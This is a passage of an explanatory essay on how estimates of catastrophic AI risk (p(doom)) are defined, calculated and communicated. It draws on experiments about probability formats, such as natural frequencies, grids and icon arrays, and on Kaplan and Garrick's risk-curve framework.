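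The category matters even more once someone does arithmetic with the number. The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the advisory panel of an institute that aims to bring mathematicians into AI safety. In a blog post, Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reckons that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, the work would be worth doing, because it would save over eight million lives in expectation. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, the sum is

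0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million

"In expectation" means on average over many imagined futures. The work saves everybody in one future out of 1,000 and makes no difference in the rest. The 0.1% also has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth, to 9.99%, would save only 830,000 lives in expectation.

Gowers states at the start of his post that he means extinction caused by AI, and the sum works only for that. It multiplies the change in probability by the whole population, which is right only if the outcome kills everyone. For any other outcome, the calculation also needs the average share of people who would die:

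expected lives saved = cut in probability × population × average share of people killed

Suppose someone reads "takeover" instead of "extinction" and uses Christiano's figures. By his estimates, most people die in half of takeovers, so between 50% and 100% of humanity dies in that half and between 0% and 50% in the other. The average takeover therefore kills between 25% and 75% of humanity. Reducing takeover risk by a tenth of a percentage point, split evenly between the two kinds, would save between 2.1 million and 6.2 million lives in expectation. If the reduction came only from takeovers in which nobody dies, it would save no lives.

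The same method gives 1.8 million to 6.0 million lives for Christiano's 46% chance of lasting harm. This figure may understate how bad an existential catastrophe would be, because the main harm may be the loss of humanity's future, which a count of deaths leaves out. Even for extinction, Gowers counts only people alive now. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes extinction so bad that preventing it always outranks every other goal.

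Gowers's calculation also depends on how far the probability falls, and p(doom) doesn't contain that information. For example, two hypothetical advisers might assess a ban on superintelligence. The first puts the chance of extinction at 50% without a ban and 48% with one, because she expects other countries to build it in secret. The second puts it at 10% without a ban and 2% with one. The first adviser is far more pessimistic, but the second expects the ban to save four times as many lives. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected to p(doom) in general on these grounds, arguing that a policymaker needs to know what an intervention would change.

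### One word, several thresholds

Forecasters usually define their outcomes exactly, but problems arise when people compare answers to questions with different thresholds. The table shows roughly what share of today's population would have to die for an event to count in some of the studies and estimates mentioned so far.

| Outcome | Definition | Share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, Saeri and colleagues | a million deaths, among other criteria | 0.01% |
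| Catastrophe, LEAP and the 2022 tournament | over 10% of people die within five years | 10% |
| "Most humans die", Christiano | over half of humanity dies | 50% |
| Existential catastrophe, Rosenberg and colleagues | under a million people left for a very long time, among other criteria | 99.99% |
| Extinction, the 2022 tournament | under 5,000 people left | 99.9999% |
| Extinction, strictly | nobody left | 100% |

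Some comparisons are still valid, because extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe with a lower threshold over the same period. For example, in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford mentions both Hubinger's estimate and the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

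Hubinger's "over 10%" was the probability that all eight billion people die by 2036. The AI forecasters' probability for this must be lower than their probability of a billion deaths by 2050, so it has to be under 5%. The two sides therefore disagree by even more than the difference between their figures. If the AI systems had given a 20% chance of a billion deaths, this wouldn't have supported Hubinger's estimate, because their probability of extinction could still have been close to zero.

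The same number can also describe two levels of harm, so "AI experts say 12%" can be ambiguous. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the 75th percentile of the same experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 was also 12%. So half of the experts gave at least a 12% chance of losing a tenth of humanity, and a quarter gave at least a 12% chance of losing nearly everyone.

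A question's title can also suggest a higher threshold than the question sets. Over 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor, though sceptical about powerful AI, agreed with the 96% because they thought this definition was weak. For the same reason, they thought the forecast was not very informative for policymakers.

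### The 2025 correction

Even the organisers of a survey can misinterpret its results. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute misinterpreted the LEAP panel's 23% for "rapid" AI progress, which was a forecast of how the panel would later vote.

Critics found two problems. The first was that panellists would be choosing the scenario closest to reality. The world of 2030 might be closest to the rapid scenario without having everything in it, such as prizewinning novels by AI and new cures for cancer. The second was that a share of votes isn't a probability. One critic compared it to an election forecast in which Joe Biden gets 55% of the vote. His chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but nobody can work it out from the 55%.

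The institute reworded both its report and its announcement to explain that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is accurate but much harder to remember than "a 23% chance". An automatically generated summary beneath the announcement still used the old wording, in which experts assign "only a 23% chance" to very rapid progress.

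### Should people give a number at all?

Some arguments against quoting p(doom) apply only when the term is left undefined. One writer on LessWrong has met people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but give a p(doom) of about zero, because they expect the AI to keep a few thousand people alive for science or trade. The writer has also met people whose p(doom) is low because they assume humanity will see the danger and slow down. A policymaker who hears only the low number may conclude that nobody needs to slow down, even though these people believe a slowdown is necessary.

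A commenter replied that people can define the term when they ask or answer the question, for example as the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence. This deals with both cases if they also state what they assume about people's efforts, but it doesn't help once someone else repeats the number without the definition.

Shapira, who asks every guest on Doom Debates for a p(doom), defends even the undefined version. He thinks it conveys only about one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, but an important one. More than a third of his guests give figures outside the range from 10% to 90%, and he finds that their policy views often follow from this. A debate between Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer to him when Tegmark gave a figure over 90% and Ball gave one under 0.1%. Differences that large probably reflect a real disagreement.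 Still, the people who expect a few thousand survivors would give Shapira the wrong answer to his yes-or-no question.

In 2008 Yudkowsky advised people not to turn vague judgments into numerical probabilities, because "numbers should come from numbers". A precise definition of doom wouldn't answer his objection, since the forecaster would still be guessing. One reply is that numbers let people check whether their beliefs are consistent.

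His alternative, to ask for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction, is also underspecified. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, since a UN treaty is very different from a change of mind among the heads of twenty laboratories. They also asked how low the risk would have to fall for a policy to count as preventing extinction, a question that requires a probability to answer.

King argues that p(doom) has become a badge of group membership, a problem separate from the number's definition and reliability. People who worry about AI celebrate when someone in power uses the term, some of them give a high figure to show that they belong, and opponents dismiss the whole group as "doomers". Narayanan and Kapoor make the same observation about the AI safety community. King would rather get people used to probabilities in harmless settings first, by saying "60% I'll go to the party tonight".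 A clearly defined probability of extinction could become a badge too, though it would probably be less catchy.

Harford doubts that a forecast would help much even if it were accurate. He retells a story about planners at a maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their numbers might have been perfect, but they hadn't considered that the power would go into laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes. Similarly, a government that knew the correct p(doom) still wouldn't know what kind of disaster to prepare for. A decomposed estimate would give it more information, so this objection is strongest against a single number.

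### Whether the number is reliable enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed case that the estimates are unreliable, and it applies to well-defined estimates as much as to vague ones. They argue that governments shouldn't base policy on extinction forecasts, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. They don't object to making such forecasts as an academic exercise.

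Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases can't supply a probability of human extinction from AI, because there are none, and that nobody has a theory of AI like the physics astronomers use to calculate the risk from large asteroids. titotal adds that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably predict a tiny risk of extinction, and would apply only to present technology. Forecasters are left with their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

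A good record on other questions might make that judgment more credible, but they argue that it can't be used to tell whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters. One gives the true probability of every event, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet an evaluator would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score.

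This is a serious problem for someone who says 1%, but less so for someone who says 10%. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 ordinary events a 10% chance and only ten happen, the exaggeration is obvious. It is harder to tell whether skill at forecasting ordinary events carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it doesn't, just as skill at predicting elections wouldn't make someone credible on the arrival of aliens.

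Shapira responded in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that Narayanan and Kapoor misunderstand the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which uses credences. That seems unfair, because they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object only to using P(doom) estimates in policy. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, argues more practically that probabilities make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor would largely agree, since they favour forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, but such a record wouldn't settle who is right about extinction.

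Governments can't avoid guessing how large the risk from AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and one reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a defensible political principle, but a government that follows it is still guessing that the risk without restrictions is low enough.

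They advise policymakers to choose policies that do some good whether the risk is high or negligible, and to ask forecasters to explain their evidence and methods. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasons at length, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only an aggregate number.

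## What experiments show about formats for probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain how they reached their estimates, but the explanation won't help readers who misunderstand its numbers. For decades, psychologists have tested how people read probabilities, mostly in experiments about medical tests, but also in some about weather, climate and elections.

### Counts instead of conditional percentages

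The standard problem asks what a positive medical test means. Suppose 1% of the women at a breast-cancer screening have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of the women who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? It is tempting to answer 80%. But that is the chance of a positive test if a woman has cancer, and the question asks for the reverse. Bayes' theorem, the rule for getting from one to the other, gives

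(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

Natural frequencies make the problem easier. They are counts in which each group stays part of the larger group it came from. In the version in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, 100 out of 10,000 women have cancer, and 80 of those 100 test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.8%.

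Gerd Gigerenzer, who also led the rain study, and Ulrich Hoffrage published the first large test of this idea in 1995. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports that participants in that test had success rates of 48% with natural frequencies and 22% with probabilities. A later meta-analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), combined 90 effects from 30 papers and also found that natural frequencies helped. But its average success rates were much lower, at 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities.

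Natural frequencies multiply the success rate by six, but three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that this is partly because many people turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck on the harder calculation. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

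Training can improve results much more. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists, 21% of whom solved the screening problem from conditional probabilities. After they learned to translate such probabilities into natural frequencies, 87% solved it. Newspaper readers don't get this training, so the 24% is a better guide to how well they would do.

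Natural frequencies help readers avoid swapping an outcome and its condition. In Christiano's estimate, every future in which most people die involves lasting harm, but most people die in only 20 of the 46 futures with lasting harm. It is easy to reverse the first claim by mistake and assume that most people die in every future with lasting harm, but someone who reads "20 of the 46" can see that futures with lasting harm are the larger group.

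Other formats can be harder to follow than percentages or counts. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies*, a 2025 randomised trial with 329 participants, compared natural frequencies with odds and likelihood ratios as ways of describing a medical test. The likelihood ratios expressed how much more often infected people test positive than uninfected people do. Participants found natural frequencies much easier to understand (r = 0.61, a large effect). They also thought the test was more accurate when they saw the odds, although its accuracy was the same. A harder format may therefore make evidence look stronger as well as making it harder to understand.

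### Do the counts help, or the groups inside groups?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained their result by evolution. They argued that for most of human history people met events one at a time and kept a rough count, so the mind should handle counts better than percentages, which are a recent invention. The rival nested-sets account is that natural frequencies help because they show which group is contained in which. If that is right, any format that shows this should help, with or without counts.

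One of seven experiments in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) compared natural frequencies with normalised frequencies, which start again from a new total for each group, such as "800 out of every 1,000 women with cancer" and "96 out of every 1,000 women without it". With similarly clear wording, 22.7% of 172 people solved the problem from natural frequencies, but only 4.3% of 164 people did from normalised ones. Both groups had counts, so counts alone can't explain the difference. The comparison isn't perfect, because normalised frequencies also require more arithmetic.

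*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews further evidence for nesting. In one training study, students learned to solve Bayesian reasoning problems using diagrams with either frequencies or statements about chances. Between 64% and 74% succeeded after training, and about 55% did a week later. The data favoured no difference between the two wordings by five to one.

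Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that nested groups had been part of their theory since 1995, because natural frequencies have them by definition. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about why nesting helps. Fenwick and colleagues think that neither account is complete, since some people succeed without counts. Advanced medical students solved 70–73% of the problems with a diagram showing all the relevant probabilities, compared with 80% with a diagram showing natural frequencies.

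For someone reporting AI risk, using nested counts matters more than knowing why they help. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and a 20% chance of an AI takeover if it does. "AI takes over in 20 out of 100 futures with AGI" is a count, but it leaves out how likely AGI is. "AGI arrives in 80 out of 100 futures, and AI takes over in 16 of those 80" includes that probability, and the reader can see that the overall risk is 16%.

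The words around the numbers matter too. In another experiment, Sirota and colleagues used a problem about a genetic test for diabetes. With earlier researchers' wording, the success rate was 3.4% for probabilities and 1.0% for natural frequencies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With clearer wording, the success rate for natural frequencies rose to 11.2%. The clearer version named the group next to each number and introduced the false positives with "in addition to those 95 people", to show that the numbers should be added.

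In a later experiment, 87% of participants could solve a purely arithmetic version, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. Many of those who failed the diabetes problem repeated how common diabetes was, as if the test result made no difference. Switching to counts may therefore not help if the writer doesn't make clear which people or futures each number refers to.

### Tables, trees and icons

Much of a decomposed estimate concerns overlaps, such as the chance that AI takes over *and* most people die, whereas the screening problem concerns the chance of one event given another. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024) therefore tested overlaps separately in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, with 335 students in Bavaria. Each student answered four questions about breast-cancer screening and four about school courses, in two of ten formats.

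The formats included plain text, a two-by-two grid, and a tree diagram, which splits a group into branches and then splits each branch again. A double tree adds an upside-down tree that splits the same group in the other order. A net diagram also shows the probability of each overlap. The table shows the chance that a typical student answers correctly, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

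| Format | With probabilities | With natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 43% | 19% |
| Tree diagram | 61% | 82% |
| Double tree | 42% | 78% |
| Net diagram | 96% | 76% |
| Grid | 97% | 89% |

Natural frequencies helped with both kinds of tree but not with the other formats, probably because the formats differ in how much work they leave to the reader. A tree with probabilities doesn't show the probability that both events occur, so the reader has to multiply to get it, whereas a grid with probabilities shows it in a cell. In a grid with natural frequencies, the reader has to find two numbers, the part and the total. The results for text are the least certain, because raw scores were slightly higher with natural frequencies, and probabilities did better only in the model, which allows for differences between students.

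Here is Christiano's estimate of takeover and mass death as a grid:

| | Most humans die | Most humans survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| AI does not take over | 9% | 69% | 78% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

Readers can find the 11% overlap without knowing any probability theory, and they are less likely to add 22% and 20%. But the grid covers only two outcomes, so his 46% for lasting harm would need another table.

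Diagrams also help with the screening problem. In the meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, adding a visual aid raised the success rate from 4% to 26% with probabilities and from 24% to 47% with natural frequencies. Probabilities with a diagram did about as well as natural frequencies without one.

Icon arrays draw every case, typically as 100 small figures with some coloured in. *Too Worried to Judge* describes an experiment in which people read about tests for breast cancer and high blood pressure. They found the information easier to understand from icons than from written frequencies. The average difficulty rating for breast cancer was 3.0 with icons and 4.1 with frequencies, and for blood pressure it was 2.9 with icons and 3.7 with frequencies. The format accounted for about 8% of the variation in ratings (partial η² = 0.084). People who saw icons were also better at telling a high probability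 of disease from a low one.

According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a June 2026 article about explaining the risk of broken bones, icon arrays reduce denominator neglect, the habit of noticing how many people are affected but not out of how many. An array for Christiano's 46% would show the 54 futures without lasting harm as clearly as the 46 with it. Arrays wouldn't work for very small risks, such as the superforecasters' 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030, which would be one coloured figure in a million.

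More elaborate graphics may not be worth the effort. One set of experiments that Fenwick and colleagues discuss found no sign that more realistic icons improved people's reasoning. Diagrams helped only when they clarified relations between groups that the text had left unclear. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary on a large review of health studies, finds too little evidence to say whether such graphics help.

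### "1 in X", percentages and fixed denominators

Mathematically equivalent formats can make the same risk feel larger or smaller. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) reports four surveys with 5,520 people in the UK. In one experiment, about 1,800 people rated five risks of dying from COVID-19, from 0.1% to 20%, by moving a slider between "very low risk" and "very high risk". Each person saw all five risks in a single format.

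Percentages produced the lowest ratings. For risks of 1% and above, ratings on the 100-point scale were about 10 points higher for "x in 100" than for percentages, 13 points higher for "x in 1,000" and 30 points higher for "1 in x". So a reader would tend to find "1 in 20" much more alarming than "5%". Because people who saw percentages might just have been moving the slider that percentage of the way along, the researchers gave another group an 11-point scale. The results differed significantly only for the 20% risk, so the slider probably doesn't explain the effect.

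*Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with about 240 people, who expected side effects more strongly after reading frequencies than after reading percentages. The format accounted for about 8% of the variation in expectations of fever after a flu vaccine, and 7% for palpitations from an antidepressant.

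The effect reverses when people produce the numbers themselves. Freeman and colleagues described five imaginary people and asked how likely each was to die if infected. Respondents gave the highest estimates when answering in percentages, lower ones out of 100, and the lowest out of 1,000. The public's estimates of extinction risk were also lower in the "1 in X" format, though the researchers had also added examples of rare events.

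Context can matter more than format. In a survey of 700 people, the difference between responses to percentages and frequencies mostly disappeared once participants read a description of the person at risk. With these descriptions, people rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with a heart condition and diabetes as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old. Similarly, a reader who already pictures AI as a killer robot or a helpful chatbot may be influenced more by that picture than by whether the number is 2% or 20%.

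People often add context to a risk by comparing it with other dangers, such as a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The people Freeman and colleagues interviewed found such comparisons less helpful than examples of people at higher or lower risk from the same disease. An equivalent for AI might be to show someone's estimate beside their estimates under different conditions, though nobody seems to have tested this.

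*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a review by researchers connected with Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, advises against comparing risks in the "1 in X" format. For example, the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear weapons. In the "1 in X" format, these become 1 in 263 and 1 in 1,351, so the smaller risk has the bigger number. With a fixed denominator, they become 380 and 74 in 100,000, and readers can easily see that the AI risk is about five times the nuclear risk.

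The review also cites evidence that people find "1 in 20" less risky than "10 in 200", because 10 is more than 1. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys by Freeman and colleagues, in which "1 in x" seemed the riskiest format. Researchers have no simple rule for how large a fraction will feel, and no format is neutral. The review suggests giving the same risk in two formats. Freeman and colleagues similarly recommend percentages as the main format, with a count out of 10,000 added because the count gives a more worrying impression.

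### Naming the outcome

Like "doom", the phrase "increased risk" can refer to more than one outcome. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities announced that some groups were "at increased risk from coronavirus". They meant that these people were more likely to become seriously ill, not more likely to catch the virus. Holford, Juanchich and Sirota (2022), in *Ambiguity and Unintended Inferences About Risk Messages for COVID-19*, asked 396 people in the UK what the phrase meant. Of these, 95% recognised the intended meaning, but 56% thought it also meant a greater chance of infection.

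The researchers then invented a virus, so that no participant could have heard of it. One group of 151 people was told only that men were at increased risk, and 74% of them misread this as meaning that men were more likely to be infected. In another group of 151, whose message specified severe symptoms, only 19% thought so.

The same correction helped little when the disease was COVID-19 itself. In a test with 474 people, run after about a year of official messages, specifying severe illness lowered the rate of misreading only from 53% to 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely explanation is that people had already decided what the phrase meant. If so, defining p(doom) as lasting harm in an article may not change how readers understand it if they have taken it to mean extinction for years. A new or plainer term might work better than defining the old one, but the experiments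 didn't test that.

Writers also need to state the period a probability covers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, calls "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%" unclear because it doesn't specify who is at risk. Its preferred wording, "every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes", gives both the group and the period. For a single event like this one, the guide treats percentages and counts as equally acceptable.

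### Words and numbers

Some speakers avoid numbers and call a risk "small" or "serious". The UN climate panel, the IPCC, also uses words, but officially defines them as ranges of probability. "Unlikely", for example, means 0–33%, so a 5% risk and a 30% risk are both "unlikely", although the second is six times the first.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the panel's terms as intended. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* reports that readers often don't, even with a table of definitions. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numbers appeared beside the words every time. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a larger test with 25 samples from 24 countries. People tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and their interpretations were again closer to the official meaning when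 the text included the numerical ranges.

Standard terms can mislead in medicine too. The review cites a study in which people overestimated the risks of vaccine side effects when they read only the regulators' words, such as "common" or "very rare".

Putting a numerical probability beside the words would help clarify phrases such as Christiano's "meaningful risk", but not a phrase that is vague about the outcome, such as Amodei's "really, really badly".

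### Ranges and trust

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust numbers and their source less. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, they gave 5,780 people facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words, and little or not at all when it was given as a numerical range.

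Freeman and colleagues found something similar in one of their surveys, in which every risk came with a range. Readers thought a 20% risk with a range of 11–23% was more uncertain than a 0.01% risk with a range of 0–0.03%, and they trusted it slightly less (d = 0.22, or about a fifth of a standard deviation). But the 20% risk was larger and also had a wider range, so either difference could have lowered their trust.

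Ranges make a forecast harder to take in. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, notes that adding a range to a single best estimate triples the number of figures a reader has to handle. He thinks one figure is sometimes enough if it suits the decision. His example is a quota for Inuit whale hunters. Scientists calculated a full range of estimates for how many whales people could kill each year without the population shrinking. The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee then recommended the 5th percentile, which had only a 5% chance of being too high. Politicians concentrated on that figure and largely ignored the rest, and the whale population grew over the next ten years.

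The whale quota was a fair single number because everyone knew what it meant and used it for its intended purpose. A range in AI forecasting is often less clear, since it may reflect different definitions of doom, as Aaronson's does, rather than uncertainty about one outcome. The experiments on trust also used quantities with a true value, such as a country's migration figures. A reader who assumes the same of Hinton's 10–20% might think researchers have measured the risk and narrowed it to that range.

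### Weather and election forecasts

Weather forecasts resemble AI risk estimates more closely than medical tests do, because both give a probability for a single future event. Susan Joslyn's research group at the University of Washington has tested many ways to present such forecasts, and Raftery reviews the results. In one experiment, people had to decide whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few mistakes when given the probability of winds *above* 20 knots but far more when given the probability of winds *below* 20 knots, even though the two add up to 100% and the information was therefore the same.

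Matching the wording to the decision mattered more than the choice between percentages and frequencies. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a takeover should therefore get the probability of a takeover, not the probability that things go well. If Christiano's figures were presented as "a 54% chance of avoiding lasting harm," that person would have to subtract from 100% to get the chance of lasting harm, and still wouldn't know that he put the chance of takeover at 22%.

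In 2009, Joslyn and a colleague also compared "a 10% chance" directly with "1 time in 10", and people understood the percentage better. This need not contradict the results on natural frequencies, because the tasks differ. The screening problem requires people to combine three numbers, and nested counts do part of the calculation for them, whereas a forecast of rain or frost is a single number. For a single COVID-19 risk, Freeman and colleagues also found that people had slightly more trouble understanding "120 out of 1,000" than "12%" (d = 0.26). Percentages therefore seem fine for one clearly defined probability, and counts become useful when a reader has to relate several.

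Symbols can also cause misunderstandings. Joslyn's group compared icons for the chance of rain, including a bar, a pie chart and a question mark that darkened as rain became more likely. The pie chart caused the fewest misunderstandings, so the researchers used it on their public forecasting website.

An election forecast can give two different percentages for the same candidate, an expected share of the vote and a chance of winning. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote, with a typical error of two percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the candidate has about an 84% chance of winning. A reader who mistakes the 84% for a share of the vote will expect a landslide instead of a close race.

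Experiments that Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes published in 2020 found that probabilities of winning an election made people more certain of the result than projected vote shares did. The probabilities also confused many participants, some of whom mistook them for vote shares. The Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite mistake in 2025, when it reported a forecast share of LEAP votes as a probability.

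### From repeatable events to AI

A search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that compare ways of presenting AI risk, although some may exist. The closest recent study is the survey at Harvard, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which reports that the audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a discussion. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. But the researchers didn't vary how probabilities were presented, so the results can't show which format the audience would have understood best.

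Some of the findings should carry over to AI because they concern how the information is structured rather than where it comes from. The chance of two events both happening can't exceed the chance of either one, whether the numbers come from hospital records or someone's judgment, so a takeover with mass death can't be more likely than a takeover. A grid shows the overlap in either case. The results on naming an outcome should also apply, since readers of "doom", like readers of "at risk", have to guess which outcome is meant. Guessing is probably harder with "doom" because the word has more meanings.

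Natural frequencies are harder to apply to AI risk because nobody can count futures the way doctors could count the real patients represented by the 10,000 women in the screening problem. Imaginary cases may still be useful. Stegmüller and colleagues describe a study in which more people solved the Linda problem, about the feminist bank teller, after imagining 200 women who fit her description. But other researchers who asked similar questions about frequencies found no consistent improvement, so the study only weakly supports describing Christiano's estimate as 100 futures.

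Counts might also make AI estimates seem more authoritative than they are. "AI takes over in 22 out of 100 futures" could suggest that someone ran 100 simulations, while "I would put it at 22%" sounds more like the opinion it is. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers draw this distinction, or whether a phrase such as "in Christiano's judgment" would prevent the misunderstanding.

Joslyn's group found that people trusted probability forecasts of the weather more, and made better decisions with them, when the forecasts were well calibrated. People who use weather forecasts can learn from experience how far to rely on them. They can't do this with a forecast of human extinction from AI, and a clear format doesn't make such a forecast more accurate.

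The screening problem has a correct answer, so experimenters can measure how often people get it right. AI risk has no agreed answer, but researchers could still test whether readers understand what a forecaster meant. They could show one group only Christiano's 46% and another group the grid, ask both how likely he thought a takeover with mass death was, and count how many in each group answered 11% or said they couldn't tell.

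Even that would test only people who read the researchers' own words, whereas most people hear about AI risk from a headline or from someone who has read one. Hubinger stated his time period clearly, yet two writers changed it to 2030. A grid or a set of nested counts may be even more likely to be altered, because it doesn't fit in a headline and an editor has to choose one number from it. To find out which formats people pass on accurately, researchers would need to ask participants to summarise an estimate for someone else and then test what that second person understood.

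## Ways to report an AI risk estimate without losing its parts

Long before anyone used the term p(doom), engineers had to choose between reporting a danger as one number and describing it more fully. They also had trouble defining "risk". Kaplan (1997) recalls in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the Society for Risk Analysis, when it was new, set up a committee to define the term. After four years the committee gave up and suggested that each author choose a meaning and explain it.

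### Outcomes ranked by severity

Kaplan had already proposed a definition with a colleague. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argued that someone who asks about a risk is really asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet consisting of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

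R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

The scenarios are broad categories that must not overlap, so that no event counts twice. The analyst ranks them by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The table shows this for an invented estimate of how many people a disaster caused by AI will kill this century.

| Outcome | Probability | Probability of this or worse |
|---|---|---|
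| Fewer than a million people die | 80% | 100% |
| At least a million die, but no more than 10% of humanity | 15% | 20% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies, but not everyone | 4% | 5% |
| Everyone dies | 1% | 1% |

Plotting the last column against the number of deaths gives a stepped line, which can be smoothed into a risk curve. Someone with these views could give their p(doom) as 20%, 5% or 1%, and readers with the table can see that all three figures express the same opinion.

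Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. They wrote that a single number isn't enough to communicate a risk and that "it takes a whole curve". For example, a 1% chance that all 8.3 billion people die and a certainty that 83 million die both come to 83 million expected deaths, but are very different prospects.

Two forecasters' curves can also cross. Suppose a second forecaster gives an 8% chance of at least a million deaths and a 4% chance that everyone dies. The first figure is lower than the first forecaster's, but the second is four times as high, so neither forecaster is more pessimistic overall. Kaplan and Garrick acknowledged that one could convert each curve into a single score and rank the scores, but only with a great loss of information.

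Whole risk curves are hard for readers to compare. *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) gives this as the reason to summarise a curve in as few numbers as possible, which is the usual approach in insurance and finance. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that their definitions had reduced confusion in courtrooms and elsewhere, but they based this on their experience as practitioners, not on an experiment.

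Deaths are only one kind of damage that AI could cause. To put every outcome on one scale, a forecaster would have to decide whether a bloodless AI takeover is worse than a war that kills 60% of people but from which the survivors recover. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for several kinds of damage, which turns the risk curve into a surface. A grid that sorts outcomes by whether AI takes over and whether there is mass death is a crude version of that surface, because it divides each kind of damage into only two levels.

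They also answered a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants, who worried about accidents nobody had thought of. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the evidence that no such accident had happened so far. Carlsmith did something similar when he said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that bypass his six steps. But years of safe operation provide much better evidence about reactors than anyone has about superhuman AI.

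*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sorts methods into levels from 0 to 5 by how they deal with uncertainty. A single best estimate, such as a headline number with a clear outcome, is at level 3. A risk curve is at level 4, and a family of curves is at level 5, where the distance between curves can show how far experts disagree.

MIT FutureTech already uses a simpler ranked format in its published heatmap of the 24 AI risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, assuming business as usual from 2025 to 2030. The heatmap shows the average allocation, so readers can see how much probability the experts gave to milder harm as well as to catastrophe.

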